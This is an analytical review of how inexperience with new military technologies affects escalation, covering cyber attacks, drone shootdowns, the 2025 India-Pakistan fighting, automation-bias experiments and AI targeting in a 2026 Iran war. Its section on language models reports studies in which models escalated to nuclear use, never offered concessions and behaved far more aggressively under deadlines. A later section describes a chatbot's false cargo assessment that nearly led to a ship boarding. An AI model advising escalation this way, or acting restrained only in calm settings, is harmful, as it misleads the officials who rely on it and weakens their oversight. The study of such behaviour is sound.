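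Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested how Americans classify cyber attacks and published a journal article on the subject in 2019. In an earlier summary for Good Authority, they describe a survey of almost 1,100 US citizens recruited through an online labour market. Each respondent read about a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure, with varying consequences. Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, lists nine scenarios for a survey of this kind, in which each type of attack on a power plant causes economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout.

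When the hypothetical attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyber attack, 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear. If people had judged only by the attack's effects, the three figures should have been about the same.

These differences are uncertain because, if the respondents were spread evenly over nine scenarios, only about 120 people answered each. The 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks would then be about twice its standard error, and the 7-point gap between conventional and nuclear attacks only slightly more than one standard error. On their own, these figures are fair evidence that Americans distinguish cyber attacks from physical ones, but little evidence that support for airstrikes is higher after a nuclear attack than after a conventional one.

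Kreps and Schneider suggest that Americans may be unable to imagine a cyber attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 because they have never experienced one. If so, inexperience explains the public's restraint, and the first cyber attack to kill thousands could end it. The restraint would last longer if it came from features of cyber attacks themselves. It is harder to identify who launched a cyber attack than who launched an airstrike, the deaths may come days later, and there is no explosion to frighten people. *Responding to uncertainty*, another survey experiment, argues that the certainty and timing of attribution affect support for retaliation more than either the means of attack or the damage.

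In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) asked Americans about hypothetical attacks that differed in several respects at once. Respondents favoured retaliation in kind, but they were willing to go further as deaths and destruction increased. Even in Kreps and Schneider's survey, two in five people would have bombed a country over a cyber attack. An attacker would therefore be taking a large risk by assuming that Americans would never respond to a cyber attack with bombing.

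These are also the views of American citizens, who do not decide how to retaliate. Kreps and Schneider cite crisis games in which American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyber attack than to respond with military force. But both sides have to recognize a threshold, and surveys of Americans can't show how officials in Moscow or Beijing would classify the same attack.

### The record of cyber operations

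So far, governments have rarely responded to cyber attacks with anything more severe. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, in a 2019 article, attribute this to the nature of cyber operations. An attack requires access to a particular network, which can take months to obtain, so a government may have no attack ready when it wants to retaliate. Even if it does, the effects are uncertain and usually limited. Using it may also alert the victim, who will then fix the vulnerability, and the attacker loses both a weapon and a source of intelligence. Few cyber attacks do enough harm for the victim to consider a military response worthwhile.

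None of these reasons depends on experience. A newcomer that greatly overrates its hackers will still find that they need months to break in. This is a problem for the strong form of the claim, because a new technology can be too awkward to use for escalation, however poorly its owners understand it.

The evidence mostly supports Borghard and Lonergan. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports that academic studies using historical data, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation. In an October 2019 report on Kreps and Schneider's article (Marks 2019, *The Cybersecurity 202*), Schneider described an emerging consensus that cyber attacks are, if anything, less escalatory than other kinds.

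Healey and Jervis (2020), by contrast, interpret the record as two decades in which cyber aggression ratcheted up. The United States and Israel damaged Iranian nuclear equipment with the Stuxnet worm, Iran attacked American banks, and North Korea's WannaCry malware disrupted British hospitals. Russia cut off electricity in Ukraine in winter and later released NotPetya, which caused damage worldwide. Healey and Jervis also warn that cyber operations may relieve pressure between rivals in calm periods but add to it in a severe crisis.

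The two accounts are compatible because they measure different things. States can do more and more damage to each other's networks without ever bombing each other. But if each attack is only slightly worse than the last, neither side learns from these precedents what the other will tolerate, and the first clear evidence may be a military response that the attacker did not expect.

### Attacks on nuclear command in a repeated wargame

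In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) simulated a severe crisis by running the same wargame with 580 people in 115 teams, at military colleges, universities and other places in several countries. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state with a rival of equal strength. In the first scenario, the rival stirred up an uprising in a disputed border region and claimed the region. In the second, the rival invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

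The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a secret way into the rival's nuclear command network that would probably cut off the rival's ability to launch. A vulnerability meant that the rival had the same kind of access to the team's network.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
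|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability panicked and fired first, although many theorists had expected vulnerable teams to do so. Their players more often said the vulnerability had made them cautious about nuclear weapons, in some cases because they doubted the weapons would work. The teams with an exploit took greater risks. In written plans for the second scenario, 43 teams discussed campaigns to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyber attack, 19 combined it with attacks by other means, and only four planned to do without it.

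Many players said they used the exploit because it was a "less escalatory option" than the alternatives, since it was covert and the rival might never learn who was responsible. But one team with both an exploit and a vulnerability told its junior commanders to launch nuclear weapons if the rival either made a nuclear attack or succeeded in attacking the command network. A rival that successfully used the exploit against that team, thinking it a mild option, would have started a nuclear war.

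This was only one team, and it planned to tell the rival about its orders, which is a sensible way to create a threshold. The game also had no opposing players, so no team had to respond to an actual attack on its command network. The game is therefore better evidence of how people justify using such an exploit than of how they would react to one. Some vulnerable teams wanted to automate nuclear retaliation or delegate it to lower ranks. This might ease their fear of losing control, but it would make an accidental launch more likely.

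Schneider and colleagues attribute the risky plans to overconfidence. The players had some reason for confidence, because their instructions said the exploit would probably work. But the instructions described the vulnerability in almost the same words, and players took it less seriously. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit also wrote one into their plans for the second scenario, although nothing in their instructions suggested they had one.

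Teams used nuclear weapons in only 9 per cent of the games in the second scenario. That is about ten teams at most, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be chance. The contrast between teams with and without an exploit is more convincing. The experiment didn't compare experienced people with beginners, but nuclear and cyber experts were among those who used the exploit, perhaps because no expert has experience of this kind of attack in a war.

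### Losing a drone and losing a crew

The threshold is clearer for drones. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg uses this contrast to introduce his argument that states respond less violently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, because the loss of a drone gives them less reason to weaken the enemy's forces and makes them less angry.

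He tested this in seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. In every game, a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally's territory. Four teams lost a Predator drone, and three lost a crewed aircraft and the four people aboard. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. They also joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". Two of the three teams that lost a crew also planned to send forces into the other country to recover the bodies.

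The result was unlikely to be luck, even with only seven games. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment would have put all three in the group with the crewed aircraft only one time in 35. A bigger limitation is that this group also lost four lives. To separate the effect of the deaths from that of the aircraft type, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers and varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. Even when the pilot survived, the officers favoured stronger retaliation than they did for a drone.

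The death of a crew doesn't always lead to strikes either. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. The United States sent a large naval force to the area, but President Richard Nixon decided against an attack.

Restraint after losing a drone may also encourage rivals to shoot down more drones. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft. If rivals shot down two crewed aircraft in every thousand flights and half of these incidents led to strikes, strikes would follow once per thousand flights. The rate would be the same if they shot down 20 drones in every thousand flights and one incident in 20 led to strikes. So drones reduce the total risk only if the milder response outweighs the greater number of incidents. States may also fly drones on missions they would have considered too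 dangerous for a crew, which would add more incidents.

In a later book, quoted in the MIT School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences profile *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Additional options near the bottom of the ladder give governments more points at which to stop, but also make it easier to start escalating.

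### The American drone over the Gulf in 2019

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the shootdown could have started a wider war but didn't because the aircraft was a drone.

That is probably right, but the United States nearly attacked Iran anyway. President Donald Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites that day, and John Bolton, then his national security adviser, later wrote that Trump's senior advisers had agreed on them. Trump said that he cancelled the operation ten minutes before it was due to begin, after a general told him that about 150 people would die, because he considered this disproportionate to the shooting down of an unmanned drone. He had also told reporters that a person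 on board would have made "a big, big difference". Trump was therefore willing to approve an attack even though the drone had no crew, but the absence of a crew gave him a reason to cancel it when he compared the two sides' losses.

Iran seems to have drawn the same line. An Iranian commander said that a crewed American patrol plane with about 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone and that his forces chose not to shoot at it. The claim served Iran's interests, but Trump repeated it and praised the decision. If it is true, two hostile governments with no agreement about drones both treated the presence of people as the important distinction. Schelling's theory would predict this, because the risk to human life is one of the most conspicuous distinctions available.

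The United States did retaliate, with a cyber attack that damaged Iran's ability to target oil tankers. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) describes this as a limited response that took the place of airstrikes. Two fairly new technologies replaced worse options, because Iran had shot down an uncrewed drone and the United States attacked computers instead of missile batteries.

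### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Most of this evidence concerns a state that loses a drone, but a state under drone attack is in a different position. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed for decades, used drones against each other on a large scale for the first time.

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and called the strikes measured because they avoided military facilities. Pakistan called them an act of war and said it had shot down five Indian aircraft. India later admitted losing some.

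India and Pakistan disagree about who started the drone exchange. India said that Pakistan sent drones and missiles against its military bases on the night of 7 May, and that it responded the next morning by attacking Pakistani air defences "in the same domain with same intensity". India used the Israeli-made Harop, a drone that circles until it finds a target such as a radar and then dives into it. Pakistan denied attacking the bases and called the Indian drones a new act of aggression.

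India then reported 300 to 400 Pakistani drones at 36 places on the night of 8 May. Its military thought they were probably sent to test air defences and gather intelligence. Pakistan denied this too. But *Pakistan's New Logic of Limited War May Not Keep War Limited*, published in War on the Rocks, reports that Pakistan used drones and missiles against Indian air defences and other military targets on 8 May, after a wider wave of Indian drones.

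On 10 May India hit Pakistani air bases with missiles, including the supersonic BrahMos. Pakistan fired missiles at Indian bases but held back its Babur cruise missile. The organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons also controls the Babur, so preparing one for launch could have looked like preparing for nuclear use. Pakistani leaders knew how India and the United States would interpret the use of a Babur, but they had no comparable knowledge about drones.

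The fighting stopped that afternoon. According to India, the Pakistani army's director of military operations phoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to cease fire at five o'clock. Trump had already announced a ceasefire and credited American mediation. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two armies had settled it between themselves after Indian strikes hurt Pakistan. Both accounts could be partly true, since American officials had been calling both capitals. Drones appeared over Indian-held territory again within hours, but neither side resumed the war in response.

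Al Jazeera's *حرب حديثة بلا نووي.. كيف يتصاعد الصراع بين الهند وباكستان؟* reports that more than 70 people had died in what it calls the worst fighting between India and Pakistan since Kargil.

Analysts disagree about how the drones affected escalation. According to War on the Rocks, two rounds of drone incursions prompted India to use the BrahMos. *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics* (Dar, 2026) argues more generally that cheap drones can use up a defender's expensive interceptors, leave less time for decisions and perhaps lower the threshold for escalation. But drones also let both sides attack without sending pilots across the border. In 2019 Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, and his safe return helped end a crisis that might have become much worse if he had died.

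It is also unclear whether either side misread the other. Drones that make a defender switch on its radars reveal where the radars are, which helps an attacker who plans to fire missiles next. If the drones were sent for that purpose, both governments were right to see them as preparation for a larger attack. India and Pakistan also had other reasons to escalate, including the deaths at Pahalgam and the aircraft lost on the first night. Inexperience with drones may have made the exchange harder to control, but the known sequence of events doesn't establish that it did.

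Analysts also disagree about the nuclear risk. Al Jazeera relays an argument from *Foreign Affairs* that precise long-range strikes may be less likely than a ground war to lead to deliberate nuclear use, but that new systems and targets increase the risk of unintended use. *On the Horizon*, a newsletter piece (safehousebriefing, 2026), suggests that the fighting confirmed what each side already believed. India could conclude that it can punish Pakistan without causing a nuclear war, and Pakistan could conclude that it must make the nuclear danger more obvious. If so, the two countries left the crisis with incompatible ideas of where the threshold is.

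Both countries have been buying more drones since. Hasnain reports in *Beyond Conventional War* that Pakistan's state-owned National Radio and Telecommunication Corporation signed an agreement with a Turkish company in September 2026 covering 100,000 small attack drones. In August 2025, Pakistan also announced a new rocket force for its conventional missiles. Keeping these missiles apart from the nuclear arsenal should make it easier for India to tell a conventional launch from a nuclear one. The separation will also give Pakistan more long-range missiles that it can fire in the next conflict without appearing to threaten nuclear war.

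## How people with little experience of AI use its advice

Officers who get advice from a machine may show automation bias, the tendency to accept its output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. They may also show what psychologists call algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a machine that is reliable. Either tendency could make a crisis worse if the advice is about whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. A well-calibrated officer avoids both because his trust in the machine matches its reliability. If inexperience with AI is dangerous, newcomers should be worse calibrated than people who know it well.

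### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's software tracks objects in the air, classifies them and recommends which ones to fire at. On 23 March, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly never reached the crew. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot after the software mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

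Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated aid first made an error, and the army's practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it easier for that error to lead to a shootdown.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. A simple lack of training therefore doesn't explain the accident, because the crews had practised treating the system's output as correct.

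Laboratory research has found the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it did worse than those who didn't. They missed events the aid failed to point out, and they followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators.

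### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft.

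In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still going through that process. A random draw determined whether the recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. Having heard or read about AI counted for two-fifths of the score. Experience, such as programming or knowingly using applications that contain AI, counted for another two-fifths. The rest came from two quiz questions so hard that only 25 people got both right.

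Horowitz and Kahn expected beginners to distrust AI, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge better when to trust it. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The results seem to fit this pattern. People with the lowest background score changed their answers 20 per cent of the time after advice from an AI. This rose to 25 per cent for people further up the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

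The top of the curve is less certain than these figures suggest. In the fitted model, the log-odds that someone with a background score of b will change an answer differ from a complete beginner's by:

1.289b − 1.547b²

By this formula, the rate falls to 16 per cent only at a score of 1, but the highest score in the data was 0.86. At that score the formula gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for a beginner. The location of the peak is also uncertain, because the formula has it at a score of 0.42 while the raw averages peak at about 0.2. So the experiment gives fair evidence that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people learn more about it, but not of the level of knowledge at which reliance peaks.

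A bigger problem is that the curve counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who corrects a mistake because of good advice has used the AI well. A better measure of calibration is the share of changes that were improvements. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, this share rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. Knowing about AI apparently helped these people tell good advice from bad.

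Skill at the task also mattered. People who got none of the practice rounds right changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right. That difference is at least as large as the one between beginners and the people at the peak of the curve.

### Cadets at West Point

Members of the public don't operate air defences, so Horowitz and Kahn later repeated the experiment with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

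| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI background score | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI's advice. Their greater knowledge of AI may not be the reason, because a person's AI background did not significantly predict these mistakes once Kahn and colleagues had adjusted for whether he or she was a cadet. Military training or the way West Point selects its students might explain the difference, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove training was the cause. The groups also differed in other ways, since the cadets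 were Americans who took part in 2025, while the others came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most of the public had used a chatbot.

The figures for rejecting good advice are probably too high. If 702 people each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 1,560 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, and keeping that answer doesn't show distrust.

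Kahn and colleagues also consider it a sign of good calibration that cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are accurate. In this experiment, however, the advice was equally likely to be wrong regardless of the description, and the cadets would have needed a record of the adviser's past answers to discover this.

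Both experiments probably understate how much people rely on AI in practice, because participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. An analyst who asks a chatbot first has no answer of his own to defend. The experiments also couldn't measure what happens when an AI fails to raise an alarm and the person relying on it does nothing.

### Trust over the life of a technology

In a 2026 article, Horowitz, who also carried out the 2009 study of new nuclear states, extends the idea of a trust curve from individuals to organisations. He divides the life of a technology into three stages. At first, people expect too much of it, and automation bias is most likely. Accidents and disappointments then create a trust gap, in which the technology keeps improving but people underestimate it. In the third stage, calibration, people's expectations come to match its performance as they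 gain knowledge and experience.

Horowitz calls the model notional and does not estimate how long any stage lasts. He notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype, and that an early accident can turn an organisation against a technology altogether. People in the same army may also be at different stages. The model is therefore more useful for describing the errors militaries might make than for predicting when a particular military will make them. He expects states' willingness to put AI into their nuclear forces to depend above all on how confident they are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

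A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, also provides some evidence against the last step. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If an AI is right for months, its users may stop checking it. Experience would then make them less careful, and they could miss new errors introduced by a software update.

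Distrusting technology that works can also be dangerous. Horowitz gives the example of the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well, which probably made the army less effective. In a nuclear crisis, an AI might process data fast enough to show that a warning of attack was false, but this would help only if the officers on duty believed the AI.

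Kahn and colleagues give a deadlier example from July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress. The official American inquiry gave a slightly different account, in which the system's data showed the aircraft climbing but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. If the crew misread the data, stress was a more important cause than distrust of the machine.

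A little distrust can also be useful. In September 1983, a new Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later said he doubted the system partly because it was new. Horowitz accepts that a small trust gap could protect against automation bias when people use AI to detect missile launches. In a case like Petrov's, unfamiliarity with a technology makes people more cautious, contrary to the strong form of the claim about inexperience.

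### Do leaders care whether crews know the weapon?

Leaders who decide whether to use a new weapon rarely operate it themselves. Ideally, they would be more careful with an AI weapon if its crew had little training. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used a wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams to test whether this happens. The players advised the US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American aircraft carrier and its escorts.

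In the first part of the game, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether the briefing described the weapon as highly or less accurate and its crew as well or poorly trained. In the second part, the president had used the weapon whatever the team had advised, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then had to plan a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

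China's attitude affected what the teams did, but the crew's training and the weapon's accuracy made no significant difference. Experts may pay too little attention to whether crews know how to use a new weapon. They may also have thought that the president's instructions, which put the lives of American service members first and avoiding escalation last, mattered more than the details of the weapon.

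The experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. If half the teams read about a well-trained crew and half about a poorly trained one, each group had about 24 teams. If about half of all teams chose a given action, the difference between the groups would have had to be nearly 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. The teams also only read about the crew, so the game tested whether leaders respond to news of inexperience, not whether an inexperienced crew would do worse.

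### What language models advise

Governments are also interested in AI that recommends what to do in a crisis. Lamparth and colleagues had three language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the same game by simulating teams of advisers. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more advanced models resembled the experts less.

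All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-3.5 was more willing than the others to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with each other, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. A president who asked such a model for a range of opinions would therefore not get one.

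*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that models acting independently in simulated conflicts tended to escalate and could get into arms races. Those models are several generations old, but newer ones have also escalated readily in simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

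Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other two models. With one, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games against those models. Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained in one setting may become dangerous in another. An inexperienced official who had consulted such a model only in calm periods would have good reason to think it cautious, but its advice could change in a crisis,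 when he had least time to question it.

These games can't show how often a real AI adviser would recommend escalation. Payne's models played leaders and had nobody to overrule them, while an adviser's recommendations go to people who may reject them. The instructions also shaped the results. They described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and some of Gemini's apparent recklessness came when it played that leader. Every game had a winner, whereas both sides can lose a real nuclear crisis. Payne also can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story that came with it. The three models in Lamparth's game differed so much from one another that results for one version may not hold for the next.

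Even so, the consistent refusal to make concessions is a bad sign, because in the bargaining model a peaceful settlement usually requires each side to accept less than it wants. An adviser that never recommends concessions would make such settlements harder to reach, especially if the person it advised trusted it too much.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, a false intelligence report written with the help of a chatbot nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Their account relies on four anonymous sources, as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes.

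Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's story of the events. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information had originated with the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

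The report alarmed commanders, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The operation did not go ahead. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

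Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch responded to CNN's questions, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reported that neither had issued an official statement. CNN's sources described a plan to board the ship, although Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says that the military nearly attacked it. One source said that the report "almost started a war", which is an untestable opinion about what China would have done. The story is plausible and fairly detailed, but without documents or an official account it is weaker evidence than the record of the Patriot accidents.

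An older case suggests that people can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States claimed to have intelligence that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks. China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, and the inspectors found no such chemicals. The incident angered Beijing but did not lead to fighting. So a single false report in 2026 doesn't show that AI has made such errors more common, or that boarding the ship that year would have led to war.

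AI may still have made the 2026 mistake harder to notice. Decision-makers are used to trusting standard intelligence reports, partly because they assume that trained people have checked the contents. The chatbot could produce a report in the standard format without those checks. The commanders who prepared the operation apparently didn't know they were relying on a machine, so they may not have shown automation bias. Years of experience with AI would have helped them only if it had prompted them to ask how the analyst had written the report.

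### New to the tool or new to the work

An analyst can be inexperienced with AI, intelligence work or both, and will miss different information depending on which experience they lack. It is unclear which kind of experience, if any, the person who wrote the report lacked.

Suppose one ship in 1,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot identifies 95 per cent of these ships from their records, but it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Out of every 1,000 ships, it will flag about 11, and only about one of them will be carrying the parts. The chatbot classifies 99 per cent of ships correctly, but each warning has only a 9 per cent chance of being correct.

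To judge whether a chatbot is likely to be right when it reports that a ship is carrying nuclear components, an analyst needs to know how often it raises false alarms and how rare such cargoes are. He can learn the first by checking the chatbot's answers over time, but he is more likely to learn the second from years of intelligence work. A veteran who has never used a chatbot may not suspect that it can sound so confident when it is wrong. A recruit who has used one every day since school may be familiar with its errors and still not realise that a ship full of nuclear components would be extraordinary.

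Frequent use may not teach people much about a chatbot's errors either. Someone who asks it to summarise documents will rarely discover which summaries were wrong. People can become comfortable with AI well before they learn when to doubt it. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, having heard or read about AI was associated with a rise in reliance from 19 per cent to 29 per cent, a larger rise than for programming or using it. Reliance fell again among the people most familiar with AI.

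The American military is giving AI to many people with little experience of it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make AI available to about three million military and civilian staff, at all levels of classification. Ynetnews reports that one aim is faster decisions, partly for fear of falling behind China. Hindustan Times, citing a CNN report, writes that according to intelligence experts, different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common standard for verifying the tools' output. An analyst who moves from one office to another may therefore have to learn again which answers need checking.

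## How much experience the United States and China have with military AI

The United States appears to have more experience with military AI than China. It has used AI to help choose targets in a large war, while China has not fought a major war since 1979. But most of what the public knows about American experience concerns one kind of system, used against much weaker enemies, and some systems that would matter in a war between the two countries are new to both.

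### Project Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how the project grew into a system for targeting and managing battles. The system combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, picks out possible targets and gives commanders options for attacking them. Google, the first contractor, let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir now supplies the main software, the Maven Smart System.

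American forces had years of practice with Maven before they attacked Iran. Officials confirmed in 2024 that its image recognition had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. By May 2025 more than 20,000 military personnel were using the system, according to India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran*, which cites the Washington Post. Users could later query Maven in ordinary language through Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic.

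The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026), also based on the Post's reporting, says that during the preparations Maven and Claude generated hundreds of possible targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance. The software also helped assess the strikes afterwards. The military had used Claude before, in operations that included the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but the Post's sources said Iran was the first large-scale war in which this technology was used.

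Most of these details come from anonymous sources. On the record, US Central Command said only that AI tools screen incoming data first so that analysts can concentrate on verification and harder questions (Manson 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot (TRT World, *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed. Public sources show that the Americans used AI widely, but not how many of the targets their analysts would have found without it.

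A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of them in advance, so nobody had to choose them at that speed. The later pace of 300 to 500 targets a day, which the campaign settled at after three weeks, is more revealing because planners were probably finding and checking many new targets as they went. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a hearing in Washington that September where critics warned that AI targeting may move too fast for the people who are supposed to check it.

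### What the Americans could learn from Iran

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while TRT World had earlier reported 175 deaths. According to a preliminary inquiry described by the New York Times, officers had worked out the coordinates from old intelligence. A partition had separated the school from a neighbouring military base since 2016, but military databases still listed the site as a target.

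It is unclear whether AI contributed to the mistake. An analyst working by hand from the same database could have made it too. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, because a military that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. As of late November, the Pentagon hadn't published its findings on Minab. It may have learned from the strike privately, but a military learns little about its software from thousands of strikes unless somebody compares the software's recommendations with what was at the targets.

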